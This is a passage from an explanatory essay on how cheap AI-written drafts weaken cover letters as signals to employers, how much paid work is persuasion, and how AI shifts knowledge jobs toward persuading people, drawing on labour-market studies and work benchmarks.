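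The second and third rows differ because scores became more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. By either measure, employers cared much less about a tailored letter in 2024.

They had good reason to. Before ChatGPT, a programmer with a better letter was more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, largely because a better letter reflected more time spent on the application. In 2024 the time that people spent still predicted good work, but employers can't see it, and the letter no longer showed it. Among applicants who used the site's tool, those who spent longer actually scored lower. (These results cover only the people whom employers hired, so they probably understate how much the letters used to reveal.)

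Galdin and Silbert found no sign that employers, even before ChatGPT, would pay more for four general qualities of a letter, which included clear English and a professional tone. Employers paid for evidence that the applicant had read and thought about the particular job, and ChatGPT could then imitate that evidence.

This threat to persuasive writing differs from the ones editors complain about. In the political experiments, a good fact could change people's minds whether a person or a machine supplied it. But a tailored letter persuades partly because few people would bother to write one, so it can become less persuasive when a model writes it well.

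### Taking the letters away

Comparing 2022 with 2024 can't isolate the effect of the letters, because AI also changed what programmers could do and which jobs employers wanted done. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the letters from the model.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, which is roughly the lowest price at which the job is worth taking. Workers choose a price and how long to spend on the letter, knowing how both affect their chances of being hired. Able workers find writing letters less burdensome, so they spend longer on them. The researchers used the model to estimate each worker's ability and cost from the prices and times they observed.

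They estimate that employers would pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th, which is a lot for jobs capped at $250. Reputation, country and time of arrival accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Letter scores were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.55 with estimated ability.

Without letters, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, so they did badly once price mattered more. The average winning price fell by 5%, from $108 to about $103. Able workers with high costs lost the most, at 24%. Workers as a group were about 4% worse off, while employers were very slightly better off because lower prices more than made up for weaker programmers.

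Nobody tested how well these people could program. The model infers ability from the time they spent and the price they asked, so it would count a slow reader, or someone desperate for the work, as able. The link between time spent and five-star ratings somewhat supports this assumption. The simulation also describes an extreme case, and the real market had probably not moved as far, because in 2024 a standard deviation in the score was still worth more than half of what it had been.

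### What employers used instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same website between January and September 2023, before and after the writing tool arrived. They measured fit by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. After the tool arrived, the link between fit and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers who had hired on the site in the previous few months discounted tailored letters the most.

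The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters the tool generated. Some of these applicants were probably using ChatGPT, but those who still wrote every word themselves had no way to prove it.

Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, and the link between that score and replies grew by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest the score is also a poor substitute for letters, because it explained little of the difference in ability.

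However, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled. The simulation had predicted almost no change in jobs filled, but it had predicted lower prices. Cui and colleagues didn't measure ability, so employers may have filled the same number of jobs with weaker programmers. But the share of jobs that workers completed successfully didn't fall, which is mild evidence against a large drop in quality. The study covers only about five months after the launch.

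Applicants sent over 75% of the AI tool's letters within a minute of clicking to generate them. Editing for an extra 3.2 minutes was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, when the average for such letters was 0.44%. This is weak evidence that editing helps, because applicants may have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

### When AI makes a letter more informative

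AI makes pitches useless for comparing applicants only if it helps the weaker ones catch up. Suppose an expert's pitch would earn 7 marks and a novice's 5. If AI adds one mark to the expert's and three to the novice's, both score 8 and the reader can't tell them apart. If it adds three to the expert's and one to the novice's, they score 10 and 6, and the reader can tell them apart more easily than before.

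In 2023, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright had 343 people write job applications or pitches for new businesses, first without ChatGPT and then with it (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026). Each person wrote for a field they had worked in and for one they hadn't. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing guessed which writers had expertise. ChatGPT increased these judges' errors by 4% to 9%. It also made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier checks, such as a background investigation.

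When the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, though, ChatGPT made the evaluators' guesses more accurate, because it helped the experts much more than the novices. The researchers had expected that someone with a career in education might know the industry's English terms and so be able to steer the model, even if her general English was poor. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

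In another experiment, described in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI mostly improved the letters of weaker applicants. The improvements were in the standard passages that matter least to recruiters, and the applicants did not get more interviews. When recruiters learned who had used AI, they valued good human letters more. This suggests that disclosing AI use, which lowers ratings of short stories, could restore some of a letter's value as a signal. Four doctoral researchers at Tilburg University ran the study with ChatGPT 3.5, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, so a current model might improve more than the standard passages.

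### Whether the writer worked harder than the reader

Oxide, a computer company, makes a related complaint in the guidance it publishes for its staff on using AI, which Willison (2025), in *Using LLMs at Oxide*, credits to Bryan Cantrill. The guidance argues that readers used to be able to assume the writer had done more intellectual work than they would have to do, so it was reasonable to struggle with a hard passage that the writer presumably understood. When a model wrote the passage, the sender may not even have read it, and the reader may be struggling with something that makes no sense.

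Johanna Larsson writes in *The social contract of writing* that she finds it infuriating to spend time on a text and then realise that the author didn't, even if the content is correct and properly researched.

Cantrill's argument is mainly about evidence and Larsson's is about fairness, and they give different answers about the engineer with the failing pump. Suppose she spends ten hours on her calculations, has a model write them up in a minute and checks the result. She has worked far harder than the head of operations, who needs five minutes to read the memo. Cantrill's worry doesn't apply, because the engineer understands every line, though the head of operations can't tell this from the prose. Larsson might still object. Oxide's guidance makes an exception for what it calls operational writing, such as documentation, where "the reader's expectation is correctness, not authorship." A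 pump memo arguably belongs in that category if the engineer takes responsibility for it.

The results from Freelancer.com support the argument about evidence, since effort still predicted good work after readers could no longer see it in the letters. They also show how the burden on readers can grow. Before ChatGPT, the average job attracted about 29 letters of 89 words. Afterwards it attracted 63 letters of 111 words, or roughly 7,000 words instead of 2,600, for a job that might pay $100. Employers skipped most of the letters and considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12.

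### Workslop

Colleagues can't skip each other's work so easily. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford call AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward "workslop". In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month (Fortune, 2025). Just under half of it came from peers, 18% from subordinates and 16% from managers.

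Recipients reported spending nearly two hours on each case. That figure has been widely quoted, but BetterUp's own researcher Alex Liebscher says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that it is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. Recipients were apparently already spending about an hour and forty minutes sorting out work done without it.

The same caution applies to the cost estimates. The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* puts the cost at $186 per employee a month, or more than $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000. If the $186 applied to every employee, the annual total would be over $22 million, so it must apply only to the 40% or so who receive workslop. The $186 also seems to count the full two hours, and if it does, the part due to AI is closer to $31.

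The damage to the sender's reputation may matter more. About half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable, and 42% trusted the sender less. If an engineer sends one polished but empty memo, the head of operations may read her next one with suspicion, or not read it. But the survey asked people about bad AI work they had noticed, so it can't show how often colleagues send AI work that is good or that passes for their own.

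Such work is probably common. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55% admitted passing off AI material as their own. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time spent on mundane tasks, though many reported gains in efficiency.

Tech Newsday's *Workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing “AI workslop”* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 American AI users by the software company Zapier. In the survey, 58% said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. Both can be true if AI saves them more time than they spend fixing its output. All of these surveys rely on people's own estimates, and BetterUp and Zapier sell services to companies worried about how their staff work.

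### Claims that a reader can check

A letter can still inform an employer if its claims can be checked. Anyone can write "I am an expert web developer," with or without AI. A link to a working online shop that the applicant built, with the owner's telephone number, is much harder to fake, and it doesn't matter who wrote the sentence around it. Some employers ask applicants to include a particular word to prove that they have read the job post, but this check no longer works because a model that has the post can easily include the word.

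Buyers distinguished verifiable claims from bare promises before language models existed. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2018), in *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?*, studied eBay sellers who said they would give part of the price to charity. Some donations were verifiable, and others were only promised in the listing. When buyers had credible signals to go on, most avoided the bare promises, and they were right to, because the sellers who made them had clearly lower quality ratings.

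Messages that take no effort to send can also work when the sender has little reason to lie. In *Cheap Talk Messages for Market Design*, Horton, Johari and Kircher describe an experiment in which employers on an online labour market could state how much they were willing to pay for experience. Under certain conditions, these statements help workers decide where to apply and what to charge. An employer who wants a cheap beginner gains little by attracting expensive experts. Galdin and Silbert think that AI could help applicants in the same way where jobs are plentiful, by letting them explain what kind of work they want. But when 60 people compete for one job, they all have a reason to claim to be the best.

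Employers can also stop relying on text. Galdin and Silbert suggest better screening that AI can't game, or short trial contracts that let an employer see someone's work before committing. Interviews, supervised tests and references serve a similar purpose. Employers have to spend time or money on all of these, whereas a tailored letter mostly took up the applicant's time. Interviewing 60 people for a $100 job would be absurd. Interviewing a few for a permanent post is more practical, but employers first have to narrow down a pool that may contain 250 or more applicants, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*.

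What employers use instead of letters affects whether persuasion or expertise counts for more. The reputation scores on Freelancer.com come from finished jobs, so relying on them rewards people who have done good work. Interviews also favour people who talk well, so a firm that replaces letters with interviews may hire more for persuasiveness than it did before.

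## Counting how much paid work is persuasion

A firm that hires for persuasiveness is betting that persuading people makes up a good part of the job. In 1995 the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer tried to estimate how much persuading goes on in the whole American economy. They gave their answer in the title of their article, "One Quarter of GDP is Persuasion". (GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.)

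Very little of that quarter is advertising, which McCloskey (2019) puts at less than 2% of American GDP in *Hayekian Liberalism Expressed in Speech Made Us Rich and Free*. Most of it is everyday talk at work, such as a manager coaxing her staff into a new routine or a shop assistant telling a customer that the dress suits her. McCloskey (2007), in *How to Buy, Sell, Make, Manage, Produce, Transact, Consume with Words*, does not count orders as persuasion, or plain information such as the price of hog bellies at half past two.

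### Weights and headcounts

The method is simple enough to repeat with a pencil:

1. Take the official list of occupations and the number of people in each.
2. Guess what share of their working time people in each occupation spend on persuasion. This is the occupation's weight.
3. Multiply the weight by the number of people.
4. Add up the results and divide by everyone in work.

In 1993 the United States had 15.38 million executives, administrators and managers. McCloskey and Klamer gave them a weight of 0.75, so they count as 11.53 million full-time persuaders. They gave the 820,000 lawyers and judges a weight of 1, so all of them count. They gave the 530,000 natural scientists a weight of 0.25, so they count as about 130,000.

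The full list of weights is in Antioch, in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century* (2013), an update by an official at the Australian Treasury. Grouped by weight, it comes to this:

| Weight | Who is in the group | Workers (millions) | Full-time persuaders (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyers, public relations specialists, social and religious workers | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | Managers, supervisors, salespeople, teachers, editors | 34.6 | 26.0 |
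| 0.5 | Police, claims adjusters, authors, some health workers | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | Natural scientists, legal assistants | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | Everybody else | 75.7 | 0 |

That makes 31.3 million persuaders out of 119.3 million workers, or 26%.

Antioch applied the same weights to later figures and got 29% for 2003 and 30% for 2009. Little of the rise since 1993 is safe to interpret, because the official categories changed after that year. The 1993 list has 100,000 actors and directors with a weight of 1. The 2009 list replaces them with 2.16 million artists, musicians, producers and directors, also with a weight of 1, which alone adds about 1.5 of the 3.75 extra points. The big group of managers, salespeople and teachers barely grew, from 21.8% of all work to 22.3%. Antioch recommends comparing 2003 only with 2009, which leaves a rise of one point in six years.

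### Changing the guesses

McCloskey calls the weights "a guess based on common sense", and Antioch calls the total a "guesstimate", so it matters how much the total depends on the weights.

Nearly everything depends on one number. The occupations with a weight of 0.75 supply 25.96 million of the 31.33 million persuaders in 1993, and managers and salespeople alone supply about 20 million. If *w* is the weight of that group, then

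share of work that is persuasion = (5.37 + 34.61 × *w*) / 119.31

where 5.37 million is the contribution of all the other groups. Every tenth added to or taken from *w* moves the answer by 2.9 percentage points.

| Weight for managers, salespeople and teachers | 1993 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 37% |
| 0.75 (the original guess) | 26% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 15% |

It isn't hard to argue for the lower rows, because these jobs include other work. A sales assistant stocks shelves, handles returns and watches for shoplifters. A teacher marks homework and supervises exams, and a manager reads reports and fills in forms. If these workers spend half their time changing minds, the total for 1993 is 19%, and if they spend a quarter, it is 12%. Even if every manager, salesperson and teacher did nothing but persuade, the total would be only about a third.

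McCloskey has since changed some of the weights. Her 2019 article uses employment figures for 2005, lowers teachers from 0.75 to 0.5, and lowers police and health workers from 0.5 to 0.25. She gets about 25%, and reports that the old weights would give 28.4% on the same figures. Her judgment can therefore move the estimate by about three points without any new facts about what teachers or police officers do.

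The guesses may also be too low. Two thirds of workers have a weight of zero, which McCloskey admits is unfair to many of them. Firefighters in a burning building sometimes have to persuade people urgently, and an airline captain has to keep a crew cooperating. If the 75.7 million workers with a weight of zero in 1993 each spent a tenth of their time on persuasion, the total would rise from 26% to nearly 33%.

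McCloskey suggests replacing the guesses with observations by riding along in squad cars, shadowing managers and interviewing people in each job about when they persuade and when they merely inform or instruct. She also suggests using sales commissions and promotions to estimate what better persuasion is worth. This estimate is closer to the evidence the sceptics need, since a person can spend most of the day on something that makes little difference to the result.

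### From a quarter of the work to a quarter of the income

The 26% is a share of jobs, while the title of the 1995 article refers to GDP. To estimate the share of GDP, Antioch notes that about 60% of American national income goes to workers. If 30% of their work is persuasion, it accounts for 18% of national income. He then supposes that a fifth to a quarter of the income from capital also comes from persuasion, for instance through brand names and trademarks. Capital receives the other 40% of national income, so this adds 8 to 10 percentage points and brings the total to between 26% and 28%. He concludes that the true figure may now be closer to 30%.

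The 18 points depend on the guessed weights, and the other 8 to 10 depend on another guess. If managers, salespeople and teachers were weighted at 0.5, the 18 points would fall to about 14. Taking pay into account would raise the estimate, as McCloskey points out, because managers earn more than the people they persuade.

McCloskey also guessed how much of the output of fifty or so industries is persuasion, including 80% for company management, 40% for art and entertainment, and 20% for property letting. The total was about 17% of GDP in 2004. She thinks this "squares crudely" with her 25% estimate, but it is about a third lower, and both figures depend on her own sense of which jobs involve a lot of talking.

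A third comparison comes from the economists John Wallis and Douglass North, whom she cites. They estimated that the cost of negotiating and enforcing contracts rose from a quarter of American national income in 1870 to more than half in 1970. Their figure includes prisons and security guards, so it is little more than a generous upper limit on part of the cost of persuasion.

### Doctors and engineers

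Even if we accept the weights, it doesn't follow that expertise matters less than persuasion, because many of the people in the table persuade by using their expertise. A lawyer wins over a judge partly by finding the right precedent, and a teacher needs to understand fractions to convince a child that her answer is wrong.

How much of a job counts as persuasion can depend on how one classifies the preparation. McCloskey gives lawyers full weight because they spend their time persuading, preparing to persuade or listening to others persuade, though in 2019 she allows that the figure might be as low as 90%. A week of reading case law therefore counts as a week of persuasion. By the same rule, the ten hours of calculations by the engineer with the failing pump would also count, because they prepare her to persuade the head of operations. But engineers aren't in the 1993 list or Antioch's updates,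 so they have a weight of zero.

The classification of doctors is equally odd. McCloskey puts physicians in the quarter-time group in 2019, because they have to persuade patients to do things like keep taking their blood-pressure medicine. Antioch's lists leave out physicians, surgeons and dentists but include other health practitioners at a weight of 0.5.

McCloskey defends counting a quarter of health workers' work as persuasion by imagining a speech pathologist with no persuasive skill, who merely transmits the information that a child who stutters needn't be ashamed because Winston Churchill stuttered too. McCloskey says this pathologist would be much less valuable. This is true, but a very persuasive pathologist who knew nothing about speech would get children to do exercises that don't work.

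Neither thought experiment can establish how much of the work is persuasion. Suppose a therapist sees 100 children, persuades 50 of them to practise, and has exercises that help 60% of those who do. Then 30 children improve. If she persuades 60 children, 36 improve. If she still persuades 50 but finds exercises that help 70%, 35 improve. If she completely lacked either ability, nobody would improve, so it makes no sense to credit a quarter of the 30 children to persuasion and the rest to knowledge.

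Each ability also makes the other more valuable. If the exercises helped 90% of the children who practise, persuading ten more to practise would produce nine more successes instead of six. This supports the sceptics, because if a model supplied every therapist with excellent exercises, the persuasive therapists would become more valuable relative to the rest, at least until the model could also persuade children to practise.

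Part of the disagreement is over what counts as persuasion. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of the evidence from advertising, elections and fundraising, deliberately includes informative messages, while McCloskey excludes mere information. In the contests between AI and debaters, the number of checkable facts predicted how far opinions moved, which fits the broader definition better. If facts do much of the persuading, most good arguments both inform and persuade, so the two are hard to separate.

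McCloskey's favourite illustration also supports the objection. In David Lodge's novel *Nice Work*, an English lecturer shadows a factory's managing director and sees that he is always teaching. The director asks his managers questions until they arrive at solutions "he had himself already determined upon". The scene shows well how a manager persuades, but the director had to find the solutions first.

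Knowing the answer isn't always enough, though. Antioch describes how the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, publicly warned of growing risks in the financial system before the 2008 crisis, and the Fund carried on much as before. When its evaluation office later asked why, the most common explanation was that staff thought financial markets were inherently stable and the danger unlikely. Some also mentioned "turf", meaning that colleagues objected to Rajan taking the lead on their subject. Rajan had the expertise, the job title and access to the people who mattered. Better writing would probably not have helped him much either, since the obstacles were his colleagues' beliefs and rivalries.

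### Efforts that cancel out

Some persuasion counters other persuasion. When two companies sue each other, each hires lawyers to convince the same judge, and only one can win.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, describe such situations with a formula. If two sides spend *R*₁ and *R*₂ on their case, the chance that the first side wins is

*f*(*R*₁) / (*f*(*R*₁) + *f*(*R*₂))

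where *f* is some function that rises with spending. In the simplest case *f* is just the amount spent. If each company spends $100,000, each has a 50% chance. If the first raises its spending to $300,000, its chance goes up to 75%. The second then has good reason to match it, and they are back at 50%, having spent $600,000 instead of $200,000. A count of the hours would show three times as much persuasion, with no change in who wins.

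In their account, the truth and the audience's prejudices matter as well as money. The truth matters because it is usually easier to find evidence for a true claim. In another version of the model, each side's chance of winning depends on how likely it is to find convincing evidence. Suppose the side that is right finds such evidence 28% of the time and the other side 12%. With evidence of a given strength, the side that is right might win 56% of the time. If both sides work twice as hard, their chances of finding evidence rise to 56% and 24%, and the side that is right wins 63% of the time. So when truth helps, the extra effort isn't all wasted. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) also find, in a later paper, *Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests*, that competitors don't use up the whole value of the prize in fighting over it.

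Some persuasion fails even when nobody is arguing against it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe experiments from the early 1960s in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch set different levels of advertising in different markets. Sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, and the company cut its advertising in most places. The design may have had flaws, but reviews of many later experiments also found that a large share of advertisements had no detectable effect. A count like McCloskey and Klamer's would include everyone who wrote those advertisements.

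Employers have less reason than economists to care that opposing persuaders cancel each other out. A company whose opponent has good lawyers needs good lawyers, even if both would be better off with none. Smaller versions of this contest happen inside companies. If the head of operations can pay for either a new pump or a new billing system this year, the two people who want the money may each spend a week improving their case. The more persuasive one is worth more to her own department, but the company gains only if the better project becomes more likely to win. If a model gives both of them a better memo, they may end up level again, like the programmers whose application letters all improved at once.

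### Social skills and pay

A different approach is to see what employers pay for. Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), used a survey in which the US Department of Labor asks workers in each occupation what their job requires. One module covers social skills and has four items:

- coordination, or adjusting one's actions to other people's
- negotiation
- persuasion, defined as "persuading others to change their minds or behavior"
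- social perceptiveness, or noticing how people react and understanding why

Deming averaged the four items and ranked occupations by the result. He did the same for mathematics, using three other items, and then divided occupations into those above and below the middle on each scale.

| Type of job | Change in share of US employment, 1980–2012 | Growth in typical hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| High social, high maths | +7.2 points | about 26% |
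| High social, low maths | +4.6 points | |
| Low social, high maths | −3.3 points | about 5.9% |

Jobs that need a lot of social skill thus grew by 11.8 points in total, and the growth remains strong when Deming leaves out managers, health workers and teachers, the groups that dominate the earlier counts. The rankings are based on workers' descriptions of their own jobs, which are a firmer basis than an economist's guesses. But persuasion is only a quarter of the measure, which also counts coordination that needs no persuasion, such as a nurse's smooth handover to the next shift.

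The pattern in the table fits the example of the speech therapist better than the idea that persuasion has replaced knowledge. Jobs that need both social skill and mathematics grew most. Mathematical jobs with little social contact, including many in science and engineering, did badly.

Deming explains this with a model in which colleagues trade tasks. Suppose an engineer needs two hours for a set of calculations and six for a budget, while an accountant needs six for the calculations and two for the budget. If each has a project that requires both, each takes eight hours working alone. If the engineer does both sets of calculations and the accountant does both budgets, each takes four hours, plus the time they need to explain their projects to each other. If explaining takes an hour, they each save three hours. If it takes four, trading saves nothing. In the model, social skill is whatever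 shortens the explaining, and it is more valuable to people who have more to trade.

McCloskey and Klamer treat time spent persuading as a contribution to output, whereas Deming treats communication as a friction. He notes that, for the same output, people who spend more time in meetings have less social skill. If one engineer gets her pump approved in a ten-minute conversation and another needs five meetings, a count of hours would rank the second as more of a persuader, although the first is better at it.

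Deming also has evidence about individuals, from a survey that has followed Americans who were between 14 and 22 in 1979. He compared their wages with their scores on a test of reasoning and knowledge that the armed forces give to recruits, and with a rough measure of social skill. A person one standard deviation above average, which means ahead of about 84% of people, earned this much more per hour:

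| | Test score | Social skill |
|---|---|---|
| Both measured together | 20.6% | 5.5% |
| With years of education also taken into account | 12.6% | 2.9% |

The two skills reinforced each other a little. In a version of the analysis that allowed for this, social skill added 4.9% to the wage of someone with an average test score and about 6.8% to the wage of someone a standard deviation above average.

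The social measure is crude. It combines how outgoing people said they were as adults, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, and whether they had joined clubs or played sports at school. Many outgoing people are not persuasive, and a poor measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, as Deming acknowledges. The test also doesn't measure expertise in a particular field, so a clever person who knows nothing about pumps could score as well as a good hydraulic engineer.

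The gap between the pay rewards for test scores and for social skill has narrowed over time. When Deming compared people aged 25 to 33 in the two generations covered by the surveys, the extra pay associated with a higher test score fell from 20.3% to 15.1%, while that for social skill rose from 2.0% to 3.7%. The link between social skill and having a full-time job strengthened more sharply, from 0.7 percentage points to 3.0. This younger comparison showed little sign that the two skills reinforce each other in pay, perhaps because its measure of social skill was cruder still. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes Across Education Groups*, used the same surveys and found that the growing reward for social skills went largely to people with a college education. This is consistent with social skill paying best when combined with knowledge,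 though education is only a rough measure of what people know.

If "persuasion dominates" means that most working time is spent persuading, the counts don't support it. They reach a third only if we assume that every manager, teacher and salesperson persuades all day. They also cover the whole workforce, including builders and cleaners, although the claim is about knowledge jobs. McCloskey and Klamer guessed the weights for knowledge jobs, which range from 1 for lawyers to 0.25 for scientists and zero for engineers.

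If "persuasion matters more than expertise" means that persuading well is worth more than knowing a lot, Deming's wage figures point the other way, although both of his measures are too rough to settle the question. His data best support the conclusion that, of two people who know about the same amount, the one who works better with others tends to earn somewhat more, and that this advantage has grown. A 5.5% premium is worth having, but it wouldn't make up for an engineer losing her technical knowledge.

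Deming's figures end in 2012, and he attributed the trend partly to computers being "still very poor" at simulating human interaction. McCloskey reasoned similarly in a passage of *Bourgeois Equality* reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 1910* (2016). She predicted that work would be more and more about changing minds, and said economists feared technological unemployment because "they do not put persuasion in the national product." She was thinking of machines that take over manual work. Her prediction is less reassuring if machines can also persuade customers or voters in writing.

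## What is left of a knowledge job when drafts are cheap

Deming and McCloskey both expected machines to push people towards the parts of work that involve other people. An April 2026 *New York Times* report, reprinted in The Star, describes offices where AI seems to be having this effect on people who write or code for a living.

Dan Sirk is the chief marketing officer of two companies. He and a team of contractors used to need at least three months to build a custom website, and now he builds one alone in about a month. A messaging strategy, the plan for what a company will tell its customers, used to take him a week, and he recently finished one in under eight hours. Sirk plans to take on a third company, but he says three is his limit because of the meetings. He already has about ten a week, including one with each company's top executives and another with each chief executive. A third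 company would add about five, and with a fourth he expects to spend almost the whole week in meetings.

That last estimate is rough, since twenty meetings fill a forty-hour week only if each takes two hours. But the time he needs for a website has fallen by at least two thirds, while each new company still requires as many meetings as the others.

### Hours and headcount

Suppose it takes 60 hours to produce a piece of work and 40 to persuade people to accept it. If AI cuts the production time by 90%, to 6 hours, the whole project takes 46 hours, and the 40 hours of persuading make up 87% of the total.

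In general, if persuading starts with a share *p* of the hours and AI cuts the rest by a fraction *c*, then

new share = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The formula applies even to jobs with little persuasion in them. For an engineer who spends a tenth of her time persuading, a 90% cut in everything else raises the share to 53%. But the result depends heavily on what else changes:

| What AI does to the 100-hour project | Producing | Checking | Persuading | Total | Persuading's share |
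|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Cuts producing by 90% | 6 | 0 | 40 | 46 | 87% |
| The same, but a person must check the result | 6 | 15 | 40 | 61 | 66% |
| Cuts producing by 90% and persuading by half | 6 | 0 | 20 | 26 | 77% |

In the last row, persuading still makes up most of the job, but the job has shrunk to about a quarter of its old size. A high share of persuasion therefore doesn't necessarily protect a job.

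Even in the second row, the bottleneck protects the task more than the jobs of the people who do it. Ten people who used to share ten such projects now have 460 hours of work instead of 1,000, enough for between four and five of them. All ten keep their jobs only if customers order more than twice as many projects. Sirk's third company will get a marketing chief without hiring a full-time one, which is good for Sirk but may mean one less job for other marketing executives.

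PolicyFly, which sells software that helps insurers issue policies, shows demand growing instead. AI reduced the time and staff it needed to set up each new customer, so it charged much less up front and seems to have attracted more customers. It grew from 20 employees to 28 in six months. Only two of the eight new people are software engineers, and several help customers set up the software or get more out of it. The chief executive, Cory Crosland, doubts that he can automate much more, because customers want a person to reassure them. It is even harder to reach agreement with bigger customers, where people from several departments weigh in.

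The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* describes a similar change for bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who counted fewer notes and sold more services.

The work Crosland describes is only partly persuasion, though. His customers ask whether they have set up their billing properly and whether they are prorating policies (charging for part of a year) sensibly. Those questions have right answers, and a friendly employee who got them wrong would reassure customers only until they received an incorrect invoice.

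Mark Ozaki of the consulting firm KPMG prefers colleagues who are always on the phone, and his team's recent history also helps explain why. The team builds a sustainability platform and sometimes had to depend on skilled coders, but it now does most of its coding with AI. A data scientist at another company said that he and his colleagues used to write code for every feature they wanted to evaluate, and now only need the idea. Coding is no longer the shortage for either man, so it makes sense that whatever is scarce now looks more important to them.

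Deming told the newspaper that social skills were always important, but that having so much information makes it more valuable "to take a ton of text and turn it into something people want". That is a strange skill for people to rely on, because turning a lot of text into something short and appealing is one of the things language models do most readily. The case for people is stronger when the reader has to be won over in a meeting, as Sirk's executives do.

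### How much of the producing AI can do

The 90% in the example is an assumption. Tests of models on real professional work can help show how realistic it is.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own past work into tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States, and each took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's finished work with the models' without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

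The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since Claude tended to write in the first person and the model Grok occasionally named itself. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as the layout of documents and slides, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. Claude came out ahead overall, which hints that presentation matters even to readers who know the field, though Claude may have won for other reasons too.

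The *Remote Labor Index* is a harder test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought or borrowed past projects from freelancers, including architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web games. They gave the same briefs and files to AI agents, which are models that can use software tools over many steps. The 240 projects had taken the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours each. An agent succeeded if at least two of three judges thought that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

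In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Many failures were crude. Some files were corrupt, and one video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model succeeded on 41.3% of projects, or nearly a hundred. That was about twice the scores of its closest listed rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

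Suppose an agent in the example completes 41.3% of the producing work acceptably and a person does the rest as before. Producing falls from 60 hours to about 35, and persuading rises from 40% of the job to 53%. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 41%. This ignores the time a person spends finding out which results are acceptable and the time a half-finished result can save. It suggests that the 87% describes where some jobs may be heading, and that Sirk, whose work is mostly text and websites, is ahead of the average freelancer.

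Neither test covers persuasion. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication between people. They also gave the models the full context, and the models did worse when they got less. At work, it often takes effort to find out what the task is. If the pump memo were a GDPval task, an experienced engineer would compare two finished memos, and the test wouldn't measure whether the head of operations read past the first paragraph.

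So even a score of 100% on both tests would not refute the sceptics' claim about persuasion. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar conclusion about whole professions. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do an entire job. The Argument illustrates the same distinction with a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings when the client decides to go to court, so the lawyer has to plan new steps. In one measure it cites from early 2026, models completed 78% of legal tasks when the steps were fixed. Agents that had to move between several programs and files succeeded only about a quarter of the time across several professions. Models have since improved on freelance projects, so those figures are a poor guide to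 today's models.

### Far more code, slightly more software

Programmers have had good AI tools for longer than most other workers, so software shows what happens later. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compares their activity over the following thirty weeks. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from ones that finish a line of code to agents that work alone.

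| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent to colleagues for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

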